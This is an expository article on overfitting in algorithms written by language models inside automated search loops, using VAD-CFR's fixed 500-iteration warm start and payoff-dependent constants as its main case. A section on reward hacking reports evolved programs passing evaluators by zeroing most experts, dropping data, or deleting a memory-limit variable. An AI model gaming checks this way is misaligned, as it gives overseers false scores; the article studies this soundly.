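# Overfitting of AI-generated algorithms to their evaluation setup

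## How language models write algorithms and how those are scored

In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that solve small games, such as toy versions of poker. In one of their two searches, they scored every program after exactly 1,000 iterations. The winning program from that search is hard-coded to leave its first 500 iterations out of the answer it returns. The score doesn't show whether that number reflects an insight into games or a fit to the 1,000-iteration test.

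An algorithm overfits its test when its gain shrinks or vanishes after the test changes in ways that should not matter, such as running the algorithm for 3,000 iterations or on a game that was not used to develop it. Overfitting is an old problem in statistics, but it takes a new form here because language models now write whole algorithms inside automated loops, so what gets fitted to the test is readable code with comments and sensible variable names.

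### One turn of the loop

A language model proposes code, and an evaluator, a fixed program supplied by the experimenter, runs the code and returns a score. Later prompts include high-scoring programs for the model to build on. This cycle is the search loop, which *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents in six lines of pseudocode. AlphaEvolve is the Google DeepMind system that produced the game-solving program.

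The game-solving run started from CFR+, a 2014 counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) algorithm. A CFR algorithm plays a game against itself repeatedly. At each decision point, it keeps a running total of each available action's regret, meaning how much better that action would have done, and shifts its play toward the actions with the most regret. It outputs an average of the strategies it used. Li and colleagues made only three parts of the code editable, which control how regrets accumulate, how the next strategy is derived from them, and how each strategy contributes to the average.

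Each turn, the system draws a parent program from a stored population, favoring programs with high scores. It then builds a prompt from the parent's code, some earlier programs that did well, and a short instruction such as "Suggest a new idea to improve the code." The language model, here Gemini 2.5 Pro, returns a find-and-replace edit that specifies a few lines of the parent's code and the lines to replace them with.

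A script applies the edit, and the new program runs for 1,000 iterations on each of four games: three-player Kuhn poker and two-player Leduc poker (both with tiny decks), four-card Goofspiel (a bidding game), and Liar's Dice with five-sided dice. For each game, the evaluator computes the exploitability of the resulting strategies, which is how much players could gain on average by switching to their best reply. Lower is better, and an equilibrium has an exploitability of zero. If the program runs properly, it joins the population, and the next turn begins.

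The loop doesn't require a reason for any edit. Some prompts call for an explanation along with the code, but the explanation doesn't affect the score.

### What goes into a score

Written out, the score of a candidate algorithm $A$ is an average:

$$\text{score}(A) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \text{perf}\big(A(g)_K\big)$$

$G$ is the set of scoring instances. An instance is one concrete problem, such as one game or one list of items to pack into bins, and the family it comes from is the domain. $K$ is the horizon, the number of iterations (in other settings, the amount of time) that an algorithm gets before scoring. $A(g)_K$ is the algorithm's output on instance $g$ after $K$ iterations, and perf measures how good that output is. In the game-solving run, perf is negative exploitability.

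The experimenter chooses both $G$ and $K$. Li and colleagues picked their four games by hand. They set $K$ to 1,000 for the CFR search and to 100 for a second search in the same paper, on a different family of game-solving methods. Neither value is derived from game theory. Computing exploitability exactly requires walking the entire game tree, which limited the whole study to games with fewer than about 350,000 information states (the situations that a player can tell apart).

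An algorithm that improves step by step traces a curve on each game, but the formula uses only one point from each curve. Suppose one program has an exploitability of 0.010 after 1,000 iterations and hardly changes afterwards, while another has 0.012 at that point and would reach 0.001 by iteration 10,000. A search at $K = 1{,}000$ would select the first program.

If exploitability differs between games by orders of magnitude, the game with the largest values dominates the plain average, and a tenfold improvement on a game already at 0.00001 barely changes it. Li and colleagues reduced this effect by keeping a separate score for each game alongside the average. Each round, the system drew one of these five scores at random and used it to choose a parent. They still picked the final algorithm by the average alone.

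Novikov and colleagues let users order tests from easy to hard, so that a candidate program reaches the tests that need the most computing only if it does well on the earlier ones. This saves a great deal of computing, but if the early tests use short runs, they may eliminate a program that starts slowly and would have finished well.

### From FunSearch to a cloud product

This line of work goes back to FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues built at Google DeepMind and described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). FunSearch evolved one short function inside a skeleton written by a human. For a packing problem, the skeleton might be a greedy procedure, and the model would write the rule for ranking the options. A search took on the order of a million samples from a fast model. FunSearch favoured high-scoring and shorter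 programs when choosing which ones to put in the next prompt. One result was a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three on a line, larger than any previously known.

AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. By Novikov and colleagues' own comparison, FunSearch evolved at most 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve edits entire files of up to hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples, and can spend hours evaluating candidates. Its best-known early result multiplies two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. The increase in program size matters more for overfitting than these records do, because a file of several hundred lines can hold dozens of hard-coded numbers, compared with a handful in a 15-line function, and people are unlikely to check each one.

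Google DeepMind did not release AlphaEvolve's code, but open versions appeared quickly. *OpenEvolve* (2025) came out four days after the date on the AlphaEvolve white paper. It came within 0.04% of AlphaEvolve's result on one of the white paper's test problems, packing 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. In September 2025, *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) presented a framework from Sakana AI that beat AlphaEvolve's packing using about 150 programs. The framework reduces the number of evaluations partly by comparing each new program with the stored ones and rejecting near-copies before evaluation.

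Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available*). The customer provides a baseline algorithm and a goal, and Google lists the chemical company BASF and the software firm JetBrains among the early users. So researchers who will publish their code for others to examine closely are no longer the only people who choose $G$ and $K$.

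### Overfitting, reward hacking and contamination

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 runs from four search frameworks and identified four ways to reach a high score: new algorithmic structure, retuning of an existing strategy, recombination of ideas the model learned in training, and overfitting to the evaluator. People often confuse overfitting with reward hacking and contamination, but the three problems need very different remedies.

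Overfitted code does the job it appears to do and follows the evaluator's rules, but its numeric values, or sometimes its whole design, suit the scoring instances and the scored horizon better than any others.

Reward hacking means that code gets its score without doing the job. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, ran search loops on ten problems from computer systems research and found several cases. One task was to spread the "experts" of a large language model (sub-networks that each handle part of the input) evenly over a set of processors. One program achieved a good balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. Another task was to find cheap routes for copying data between clouds, and some programs cut the cost by 90% by leaving out part of the data. In a third task, a program deleted the variable that held the memory limit, caught the resulting error,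 and kept running without a limit.

Someone who reads such code closely can see the cheat, and a better evaluator can block it. Cheng and colleagues stopped the trick with the experts by requiring at least one copy of every expert. No comparable rule exists for a fitted number such as 500, because an evaluator could hardly forbid a particular value.

Contamination means that the language model's training data already contained the test answers or a published solution. Cheng and colleagues started one search, for a way to order database transactions, from a random scheduler. It arrived at the best published method, and they attributed this to the model probably having seen the paper. Contamination does not make the algorithm worse, and it may work well everywhere, but the claim that the search discovered it does not hold.

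Contamination can even make a gain look smaller. Lange and colleagues used 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, to evolve a procedure for prompting a language model, then tested the procedure on problems from other years. It helped less on the 2023 problems than on the 2025 ones. They suspect the 2023 problems were in the model's training data, which would have left little room for improvement.

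Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that if a program beats the best known result on an open problem, the model cannot have copied that result from its training data. This is a good argument against contamination, but it doesn't address overfitting. A program that copies no published code can beat every earlier algorithm on four games at 1,000 iterations, and its lead can still depend on those games and that number of iterations.

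The three problems can also occur together. Reward hacking is unlikely in the game-solving program, because the evaluator computes exploitability exactly and the code visibly works as a CFR algorithm, but whether the program overfits is still an open question.

### Why a fit is hardest to see in a constant

A constant is a number written into the code, such as a threshold, an exponent or a cap. Whole mechanisms can also overfit to a test. Li and colleagues found some in their own winning algorithm that helped on the four games used for scoring but contributed little elsewhere. Constants get much less scrutiny than mechanisms, because a reader who sees ten lines of unfamiliar logic will ask what they are for.

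Numeric constants are the easiest part of a program to change. Swapping 0.9 for 0.95 is a one-line edit, and the program will almost always still run, whereas a rewrite of the update rule may crash or return nonsense. The loop can therefore try many values at little risk, and Pelleriti and colleagues found that adjusting constants was the most common kind of edit in their runs. In the mathematical tasks, the best programs ended with a median of 1.70 times as many numeric constants as the starting program, while their length grew by a factor of only 1.33. In the competitive programming tasks, where the starting programs were already large, neither the number of constants nor the length changed much.

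Language models also do not have to justify the constants they choose. Novikov and colleagues give an illustrative edit in which the model improves an image classifier. The model explains why it adds weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, and sets the penalty to 0.0001. It does not explain why it chose 0.0001 over 0.001. Most human programmers would not explain this either, so the omission looks normal.

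Constants in evolved code can look like deliberate design choices. One of the examples in *OpenEvolve* begins with a random search for the lowest point of a bumpy function, with a default of 1,000 iterations. The loop turned it into simulated annealing, a method that accepts bad moves freely while a "temperature" is high and accepts fewer as it falls. The evolved code starts at a temperature of 100 and multiplies it by 0.99 at every step. After 1,000 steps the temperature is about 0.004, low enough to settle into a minimum. After only 100 steps it is still about 37, so high for this function that the program accepts nearly every bad move. A run of 10,000 steps would spend more than nine tenths of them accepting almost no bad moves. So 0.99 suits a run of roughly the default length. But it is also a common textbook value, and the code doesn't show whether the search selected it or the model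 just reproduced the value most common in its training data.

The cooling rate is tied to $K$, and other constants are tied to $G$. The game-solving program never lets a cumulative regret fall below −20, with a comment that this limit is there "to prevent regret lock-in and improve adaptability". That purpose is sensible, but regret is measured in the units of the game's payoffs. If the stakes double, every regret doubles and the strategy of the game stays the same, but the limit of −20 takes effect twice as early.

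## A threshold of 500 in an algorithm scored at 1,000 iterations

The game-solving algorithm with the threshold of 500 is VAD-CFR (volatility-adaptive discounted CFR). Li and colleagues published it in February 2026 and later revised the paper. In the first version, VAD-CFR matched or beat the best human-designed algorithms on 10 of 11 games. The revised version covers 18 games, including the four scoring games, and VAD-CFR has the lowest exploitability on 15 of them. Even so, the new abstract describes it only as "consistently competitive" with human designs.

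The search did not use most of these games, but the evaluation runs for the same 1,000 iterations in every game. This matters for the threshold of 500 because of what a CFR algorithm averages.

### Regrets, the current strategy and the average

Take one decision point in a poker game, where a player can fold, call or raise. In the first iteration, the player chooses each action a third of the time. Suppose that against the opponent's present strategy, folding is worth −1, calling 1 and raising 3. The player's mix is then worth 1, so the regrets are −2 for folding, 0 for calling and 2 for raising. In symbols, the regret of action $a$ at iteration $t$ and its running total after $T$ iterations are

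$$r^t(a) = v^t(a) - v^t, \qquad R^T(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r^t(a)$$

where $v^t(a)$ is the value of the action and $v^t$ the value of the mix. The next strategy plays each action in proportion to its total and treats negative totals as zero:

$$\sigma^{T+1}(a) = \frac{\max(R^T(a), 0)}{\sum_b \max(R^T(b), 0)}$$

This rule is regret matching. If no total is positive, the player goes back to choosing evenly.

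In the example, the player now always raises. The opponent has adapted, so suppose that folding and raising are each worth −1 and calling is worth 1. Always raising is worth −1, which is 2 less than calling, so the total for calling rises by 2 and the other totals stay the same. The totals are now −2 for folding, 2 for calling and 2 for raising, so the third strategy calls half the time and raises half the time.

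The values are "counterfactual" because they assume that the player tries to reach this decision point, so they are weighted only by the chance that the cards and the opponents' choices allow it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this weighting keeps the updates going even at decision points the player rarely visits.

The current strategy, from the latest iteration, can swing back and forth indefinitely, so CFR outputs the average strategy instead. After three iterations of the example, the average folds 11% of the time, calls 28% and raises 61%. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average provably approaches an equilibrium. Total regret over $T$ iterations grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, so regret per iteration shrinks toward zero. If regret per iteration is at most $\epsilon$ for both players, neither can gain more than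 $2\epsilon$ by deviating from the average strategies. Zhang, McAleer and Sandholm (2026), in *Faster Game Solving via Hyperparameter Schedules*, therefore describe CFR as an anytime algorithm, one that gives good output whenever someone stops it.

The 11% of folding in the example comes entirely from the first iteration, when the player knew nothing. In a plain average, the influence of early iterations fades slowly, and much of the progress in CFR since 2014 has come from making it fade faster. CFR+ gives iteration $t$ a weight of $t$ in the average and resets negative regret totals to zero. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the error of plain CFR falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, and that of CFR+ in practice in proportion to $1/T$. Discounted CFR, from 2019, also shrinks old regret totals a little at every step.

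### Sixteen constants

VAD-CFR builds on Discounted CFR. At each iteration it multiplies an old positive total by $t^\alpha/(t^\alpha+1)$ and an old negative total by $t^\beta/(t^\beta+1)$, and it uses weights of $t^\gamma$ to make later iterations count more in the average. Zhang and colleagues report that the inventors of Discounted CFR recommend 1.5, 0 and 2 for the three exponents. VAD-CFR starts with 1.5, −0.1 and 2, so at least two of its starting values are standard.

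The rest is more unusual. The code tracks the size of recent regrets, labeled volatility, and discounts old regrets faster when volatility is high. It raises every positive regret by 10%. When it picks the next strategy, it counts the latest regret a second time as a prediction of the next one, and this "optimism" fades over the run. It leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average and weights the later ones partly by the size of their regrets.

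All this takes sixteen named constants, compared with three in Discounted CFR. They can be sorted by what they measure:

| Measured in | Constant | Value | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations | Warm start | 500 | Number of early iterations left out of the average |
| Iterations | Optimism decay | 100 | Iteration by which the extra weight on the latest regret has halved |
| Iterations | Volatility memory | 0.1 | Weight of the newest regret in the volatility estimate, equivalent to remembering about ten updates |
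| Payoffs | Regret cap | −20 | Lowest value a regret total may take |
| Payoffs | Assumed maximum regret | 2.0 | Regret size that counts as full volatility |
| Pure number | Discount exponents | 1.5 and −0.1 | How fast old positive and negative regrets fade |
| Pure number | Volatility sensitivities | 0.5 and 1.5 | How strongly volatility changes the discounting and the averaging |
| Pure number | Boost | 1.1 | Factor on new positive regrets |
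| Pure number | Starting optimism | 1.0 | Initial extra weight on the latest regret |
| Pure number | Strategy exponent | 1.5 | Tilts the next strategy toward the leading actions |
| Pure number | Averaging exponent and its limit | 2.0 and 4.0 | How much later iterations outweigh earlier ones |
| Pure number | Regret-size exponents | 1.5 and 0.5 | How the size of a regret affects an iteration's weight in the average |

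Any constant, even a pure number, can be overfitted to the four scoring games. But the meaning of the constants in the first two groups also changes with the length of the run or the size of the stakes. A threshold of 500 is half of a 1,000-iteration run but a twentieth of a 10,000-iteration run, and a regret of 2.0 becomes relatively smaller as the stakes rise.

Some of the constants have no effect. The averaging exponent starts at 2 and volatility can add at most 1.5, so the exponent never reaches its limit of 4. Two unnamed lower limits of 0.1 apply to other quantities that never fall below 1. Dead code doesn't lower a program's score, so selecting by score doesn't filter it out. A number's presence in the winning program is therefore weak evidence that it helped.

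### Stopping early and running long

During the first 500 iterations, VAD-CFR plays and learns normally, but the totals from which it computes its average strategy stay at zero. Turning them into probabilities would mean dividing zero by zero, so the surrounding program needs a default. OpenSpiel, the open-source library from which Li and colleagues took their games, assigns equal probability to every legal action. If their evaluator does the same, stopping VAD-CFR after 499 iterations would return a strategy that acts at random, as if the algorithm had never run. The current strategy may be quite good by then, but it isn't part of the output. Plain CFR would return a usable average at that point, so VAD-CFR loses its anytime property for any run of up to 500 iterations because of the warm start.

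The code describes the 500 only as the number of initial iterations to skip. Li and colleagues justify a "burn-in" period on the grounds that early strategies are erratic and would distort the final average. This is a good reason for a delay, but it applies equally well to a delay of 200 iterations or a third of the run.

People have arrived at something very similar by hand. One of the human-designed algorithms that Li and colleagues compare with VAD-CFR is HS-PCFR+(30), by Zhang and colleagues. At every iteration it multiplies the accumulated average by $(t/(t+1))^\gamma$ before adding the new strategy, with

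$$\gamma = 30 - \frac{5t}{n}$$

where $n$ is the total number of iterations in the run. Earlier algorithms used an exponent of about 2. With an exponent near 30, the first half of a run ends up contributing less than a ten-millionth of the average, which in practice is a warm start of $n/2$. Across ten games at 1,000 iterations, the exploitability of HS-PCFR+(30) was lower than that of the best earlier algorithm by 12.5 orders of magnitude on average.

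HS-PCFR+(30), a careful human design, also discards about half of a 1,000-iteration run, which is the best evidence that the warm start in VAD-CFR reflects something real about games. But HS-PCFR+(30) takes the length of the run, $n$, as an input. In a run of 10,000 iterations, it would give almost no weight to the first 5,000, while VAD-CFR would still leave out only 500.

Zhang and colleagues also chose their starting exponents by looking at results after 1,000 iterations, so they ran the same risk of overfitting to that number of iterations. They then ran their algorithms for 10,000 iterations on several games and found that the algorithms kept their lead over earlier methods. Li and colleagues report no such run for VAD-CFR.

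Zhang and colleagues call 1,000 iterations a typical stopping time in CFR practice, so the choice is not arbitrary. Anyone who follows that convention will run VAD-CFR for the same number of iterations used to select the threshold of 500, but someone with a larger game or a tighter error target will run it for longer.

The optimism constant of 100 raises the same concern, but a milder one, because its effect changes gradually and there is no iteration before which the algorithm has no output. The extra weight on the latest regret is $1/(1+t/100)$, which falls to a half at iteration 100 and a tenth at iteration 900. A run of 100 iterations would therefore be strongly optimistic throughout, while in a run of 10,000 the extra weight would be very small for nearly all iterations.

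### Ten times the stakes

Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten changes neither its equilibria nor the behavior of regret matching. In the poker example, the totals −2, 2 and 2 become −20, 20 and 20, and the player still calls half the time and raises half the time. For any factor $c > 0$,

$$\frac{\max(cR(a), 0)}{\sum_b \max(cR(b), 0)} = \frac{\max(R(a), 0)}{\sum_b \max(R(b), 0)}$$

because $c$ cancels. The same holds for CFR+ and Discounted CFR, whose weights depend only on the iteration number. Exploitability grows tenfold, since it is measured in payoffs, but the sequence of strategies is identical.

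VAD-CFR's volatility measure depends on the size of a game's stakes. The code divides the size of recent regrets by an assumed maximum of 2.0 to get a volatility between 0 and 1. That maximum makes sense for a game in which the winner gains one unit and the loser loses one, because no regret can exceed 2. With stakes of ten units, the maximum is 20, but the code still divides by 2.0 and caps the result at 1.

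At a decision point where the largest regret has been steady at 0.2, volatility is 0.1, and at the hundredth iteration the algorithm keeps 33% of an old negative regret total. If the stakes are ten times higher, the regret is 2, volatility is 1, and the algorithm keeps only 6%. The optimism weight also drops by about half.

The average changes much more. At the original stakes, an iteration near 1,000 whose largest regret at a decision point is 0.2 gets about 2.7 times the weight of one with no regret there. At ten times the stakes, it gets about 11,700 times the weight, because volatility raises the exponent on the iteration number from 2 to as much as 3.5. At iteration 1,000, that full increase would multiply the weight by more than 30,000. A few volatile iterations could then dominate the output.

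This also makes the code's comments misleading. One factor in the weight is labeled as being for "stability", and on its own it does reduce the influence of iterations with large regrets, cutting the weight to about a quarter at a regret of 2. But the change in the exponent outweighs this effect, so the combined formula favors turbulent iterations.

The regret cap of −20 is even odder, because it has no effect in a game with stakes of one unit. No single regret in such a game is below −2, and the discounting removes at least half of an old negative total at every iteration, so a total can never fall below −4. Any cap at −4 or lower would therefore give the same score. If the stakes are ten times larger, single regrets can reach −20 and the cap starts to matter. The cap is supposed to prevent "regret lock-in", but the discounting already does that.

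So a change that leaves the game strategically identical alters what VAD-CFR does at nearly every step. Only a run could show whether it also makes the results worse. Users can avoid the problem by first rescaling payoffs to a fixed range, if they know they need to. Li and colleagues' simplified version of the algorithm, WOP-CFR, has no constants measured in payoffs, but it keeps both the 500 and the 100.

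Li and colleagues do not prove that VAD-CFR converges, whereas Zhang and colleagues prove worst-case bounds for their schedules in two-player games, under the simplifying assumption that both players update at the same time. VAD-CFR also comes from a single AlphaEvolve run. If several independent runs had all produced a warm start near 500, it would be harder to attribute the number to one model's guess, though fitting to the 1,000-iteration horizon could still explain it.

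### A schedule that ends at 75 out of 100

The second search, which scored candidates after 100 iterations, produced SHOR-PSRO, whose code has a similar feature. PSRO (policy-space response oracles) builds a collection of complete strategies for each player. In each iteration, it works out how the strategies fare against one another, chooses a mixture of them, and expands each player's collection with the best reply to the opponents' mixture. Li and colleagues let the search rewrite the two rules for choosing mixtures, one for growing the collections and one for producing the final answer.

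SHOR-PSRO's rule for growing the collections initially gives 30% of the weight to a smoothed version of whichever single strategy currently does best, and this share falls steadily to 5%. The smoothing temperature falls from 0.5 to 0.01, and a bonus for rarely used strategies falls from 0.05 to 0.001. All three reach their final values at iteration 75.

A scored run therefore spends its first three quarters on the schedule and its last quarter at the final settings. At iteration 50 the share is still 13%, so a run that ends there never reaches the final settings. A run of 1,000 iterations would finish the schedule within its first tenth. The 75 may matter less than the 500, however, because Li and colleagues found that the algorithm did slightly better on held-out games without the schedule.

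The size of the stakes also affects SHOR-PSRO, because its smoothing temperature applies to raw payoffs. Multiplying the stakes by ten has the same effect on the smoothing as dividing the temperature by ten. The algorithm divides its regret updates by the largest one, and a comment gives "scale-invariance" as the purpose, but this division doesn't rescale the payoffs used in the smoothing.

SHOR-PSRO also contains limits that a scored run never reaches. To choose a mixture while growing the collections, it runs an inner loop of 1,000 steps, plus 20 for every strategy added, up to a maximum of 5,000. If each player starts with one strategy and gains one per iteration, the loop is at about 3,000 steps at scoring, and the maximum takes effect only at 201 strategies. The rule for the final answer has a maximum of 15,000 steps, which takes effect at 141 strategies. Because these maximums didn't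 affect any score, they can't be fitted to the scored horizon. But in a run of 300 iterations both would apply, and the inner loops would stop getting longer while the collections kept growing.

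## Why the best constant changes with the horizon

The share of the average that a threshold of 500 removes depends on how long the algorithm runs. The share is easiest to calculate for WOP-CFR, the simplified version of VAD-CFR, which weights iteration $t$ by $t^2$ (times the player's chance of reaching the decision point). If WOP-CFR had no warm start, the first 500 iterations of a $T$-iteration run would hold this share of the total weight:

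$$\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{500} t^2}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} t^2} \approx \left(\frac{500}{T}\right)^3$$

The skipped iterations carry 58% of the weight at $T = 600$, 12.5% at the scored horizon of 1,000, and 0.0125% at 10,000. To remove 12.5% of the weight from a run of 10,000 iterations, the code would have to skip the first 5,000.

Early strategies with a small share of the weight can still make the average much more exploitable if they are bad enough. When Li and colleagues removed the warm start from VAD-CFR, its exploitability at 1,000 iterations typically rose about a hundredfold on games outside the scoring set. In a two-player game, a weighted average of two strategies is at most as exploitable as the weighted average of their exploitabilities. With weights of $t^2$, a hundredfold rise therefore requires the first 500 strategies, taken together, to be nearly 800 times as exploitable as the rest.

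At 10,000 iterations, strategies that bad would add at most about a tenth of the exploitability the algorithm had reached at 1,000. That is negligible if the algorithm has improved little since then, but not if it has improved a hundredfold. So skipping the first 500 iterations probably matters much less in a long run, but this doesn't follow from the weights alone.

### A toy model of the threshold

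A toy model shows why any threshold is a compromise. It illustrates averaging in general and does not model the games, which Li and colleagues run without randomness.

Suppose an algorithm estimates a single number. Its guess at iteration $t$ is too high by $1/\sqrt{t}$, plus independent noise with a variance of 0.284. The algorithm skips the guesses from the first fraction $f$ of the run and outputs the plain average of the rest. Skipping more of the run removes the guesses with the largest systematic error but leaves fewer guesses to average out the noise.

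The systematic error of the average is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)T}\int_{fT}^{T}\frac{dt}{\sqrt{t}} = \frac{2}{(1+\sqrt{f})\sqrt{T}}$$

and the noise contributes a variance of $0.284/((1-f)T)$. Squaring the first term, adding the second and multiplying by $T$ gives

$$T \times \text{mean squared error} = \frac{4}{(1+\sqrt{f})^2} + \frac{0.284}{1-f}$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $T$, so the same fraction is best for every horizon. It is 4.28 if the average includes everything and reaches its minimum of 1.94 at $f = 0.5$. A program with a fixed threshold of 500 skips the best fraction only when $T$ is 1,000:

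| Horizon | Share of the run skipped by a threshold of 500 | Error cut by the threshold of 500 | Error cut by skipping half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 83% | 35% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 55% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 31% | 55% |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 12% | 55% |

Both cuts are relative to averaging the whole run. With a horizon of 500 or less, the fixed threshold gives no output. Above that, up to about 548, it does worse than averaging everything because so few guesses remain. In long runs it always helps a little, so a user who tried it at 100,000 iterations would see an improvement and might not suspect a problem, even though the error would be almost twice what skipping half would give.

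The variance of 0.284 was chosen to make the best fraction exactly one half. With a variance of 1, the best fraction would be 29%, and with 0.05 it would be 74%. So replacing 500 with $T/2$ would remove the dependence on the horizon, but the fraction could still be fitted to the scoring instances.

In the toy model, early guesses can also be discounted without a threshold. Averaging the whole run with weights of $t^2$ gives 1.95, within 1% of the best threshold, and uses no constant tied to $T$. Adding a threshold at the halfway point improves this by only 1.5%. VAD-CFR already has weights that grow like this, yet removing its warm start still made it perform much worse at 1,000 iterations. The early strategies in those games must be far worse, relative to the later ones, than the toy model assumes, so the model's percentages can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in VAD-CFR.

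### Averaging the last half of a run

Skipping the first half of a run has a solid basis in optimization theory. In *Making Gradient Descent Optimal for Strongly Convex Stochastic Optimization*, Rakhlin, Shamir and Sridharan (2011) studied stochastic gradient descent, which minimizes a function by repeatedly stepping downhill along a noisy estimate of the slope. They proved that on some bowl-shaped functions, the error of the usual output, the average of all the points visited, shrinks only in proportion to $\log(T)/T$ after $T$ steps. If the output is the average of only the last $\alpha T$ points, which they call suffix averaging, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ for any fixed fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

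In their simplest example, the lowest point is in a corner of the allowed region. The algorithm can approach it only from one side, so the errors of successive points never cancel, as with the systematic error in the toy model. Their general bound on the expected error is

$$\frac{2 + 2.5\log\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{G^2}{\lambda T}$$

where $G$ limits the size of the slope estimates and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the function curves. The first factor is 7.5 for the last half of the run and reaches its minimum, 7.1, at an $\alpha$ of about 0.65. Rakhlin and colleagues advise against using this formula to choose $\alpha$, because the constants in it may be loose. They used one half in their own experiments, and averaging the whole run did worst on all three real datasets. *Tight Analyses for Non-Smooth Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) later proved that the average of the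 last half also achieves the best possible rate with high probability, and not only in expectation.

These theorems are for a threshold of $T/2$. With a fixed threshold of 500, $1-\alpha$ equals $500/T$, and the logarithm in the bound becomes $\log(T/500)$. The first factor rises from 7.5 at 1,000 iterations to 10 at 10,000 and 15 at 100,000, so the bound returns to the $\log(T)/T$ rate that suffix averaging was designed to avoid. CFR is a different kind of algorithm, so the bounds don't apply directly to VAD-CFR, but the theory supports leaving out a fixed fraction of the run rather than a fixed number of iterations.

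### Fixed-horizon and anytime algorithms

A fixed-horizon algorithm takes $T$ as an input and sets its constants accordingly. The textbook example is online gradient descent, which makes a series of decisions and adjusts each one by a step of size $\eta$ against the latest slope. Its total regret is at most

$$\frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2 T}{2}$$

where $D$ is the width of the region of possible decisions and $G$ limits the slope. Small steps make the first term large, because the algorithm takes a long time to get anywhere. Large steps make the second term large, because it keeps overshooting. The best compromise is $\eta = D/(G\sqrt{T})$, which gives a bound of $DG\sqrt{T}$.

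If someone sets the step size for 1,000 rounds and then runs the algorithm for 100,000, the worst-case bound is about five times what the right step size would give. The ratio is the same if they stop after 10 rounds. An anytime version doesn't need to know $T$ in advance. It shrinks the step as it goes, using $\eta_t = D/(G\sqrt{t})$, and its bound is $1.5\,DG\sqrt{T}$ at every horizon, which is 50% larger than the bound for a fixed step size chosen for the correct $T$.

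HS-PCFR+(30), the human-designed game solver, is a fixed-horizon algorithm in this sense, but VAD-CFR is not. The programming interface made a constant like 500 likely, because Li and colleagues' code skeleton passes the current iteration number to the three editable parts, but not the total number of iterations, $T$. Without $T$, they couldn't use a threshold of $T/2$, so the simplest way to skip half of a 1,000-iteration run was to write 500.

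The doubling trick is a standard way to convert a fixed-horizon algorithm into an anytime one. It runs the algorithm with a guessed horizon and restarts it with a longer one whenever the run reaches that horizon, as described in *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018). In the classic version, the guess doubles each time. If regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the total regret across all runs is at most about 3.4 times that of a single run with the right horizon.

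*Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2025) applies the trick to choosing among options whose rewards increase the more often they are tried. For each guessed horizon $T'$, the algorithm spends the first $T'/2$ steps estimating how good the best option is and the other $T'/2$ exploiting that estimate. This also splits a run in half, but the half is written as a fraction, so it grows with the guess. The drawback is a weak guarantee, with a factor of 2,048 in its denominator.

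The doubling trick also works for the scale of the payoffs. *Truth and Regret in Online Scheduling* (2017) applies it to an algorithm that needs both the horizon and the range of possible rewards in advance. The range starts at a guess of 1 and doubles whenever a reward falls outside it, and a second layer of doubling handles the horizon. The same method could replace the constant 2.0 that VAD-CFR assumes as its maximum regret.

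With a warm start, only the average has to start again, so restarting the whole algorithm would be wasteful. Rakhlin and colleagues suggest dividing the run into stretches of exponentially growing length and averaging only within the current stretch. *Stochastic Gradient Descent for Non-smooth Optimization* (2012) similarly proposes keeping suffix averages for stopping times that successively double.

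A program could start a new average at iterations 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, keep the two most recent averages, and output the older one. This output would always leave out the first quarter to half of the run. In the toy model, it would cut the error by 50% to 55% at any horizon of at least a few dozen iterations. The program would require storing one extra average.

A score taken at 1,000 iterations does not favor such a program. In the toy model, a threshold at 500, a threshold at $T/2$ and an average restarted at iteration 512 all score 1.94 at that horizon. Their scores differ only when the programs run for more or fewer iterations.

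### Short-horizon bias in learned optimizers

Researchers ran into this problem years before language models wrote algorithms, when they tried to automate the choice of learning rate, the step size used in training a neural network. Each trial meant training a network, so they kept the trials short and hoped the results would carry over to long runs. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that results from short trials often don't carry over.

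The first analysis used a function of 1,000 variables that is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, with noisy slopes. One schedule set the learning rate and momentum at each step to minimize the loss right after that step. A second was optimized for the loss after 250 steps. The first schedule ended with a loss of 63.86, the second with 4.25, and the best fixed setting with 42.19.

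In the steep directions, noise keeps the algorithm bouncing from side to side, and a smaller learning rate reduces this immediately. But small steps make almost no progress in the flat directions. The short-sighted schedule therefore improves right away and then makes little further progress, while the other schedule keeps its learning rate high for about 50 steps before lowering it.

Wu and colleagues then trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, with a learning rate that followed

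$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha_0}{(1 + t/5000)^\beta}$$

A search for the best starting rate $\alpha_0$ and exponent $\beta$ covered runs of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The best exponent for 100 steps was more than a hundred times as large as the best one for 20,000. Using the 100-step schedule for 20,000 steps gave a final training loss more than a thousand times higher than using the schedule tuned for 20,000 steps. The gap in classification errors was smaller, but the network was still badly undertrained.

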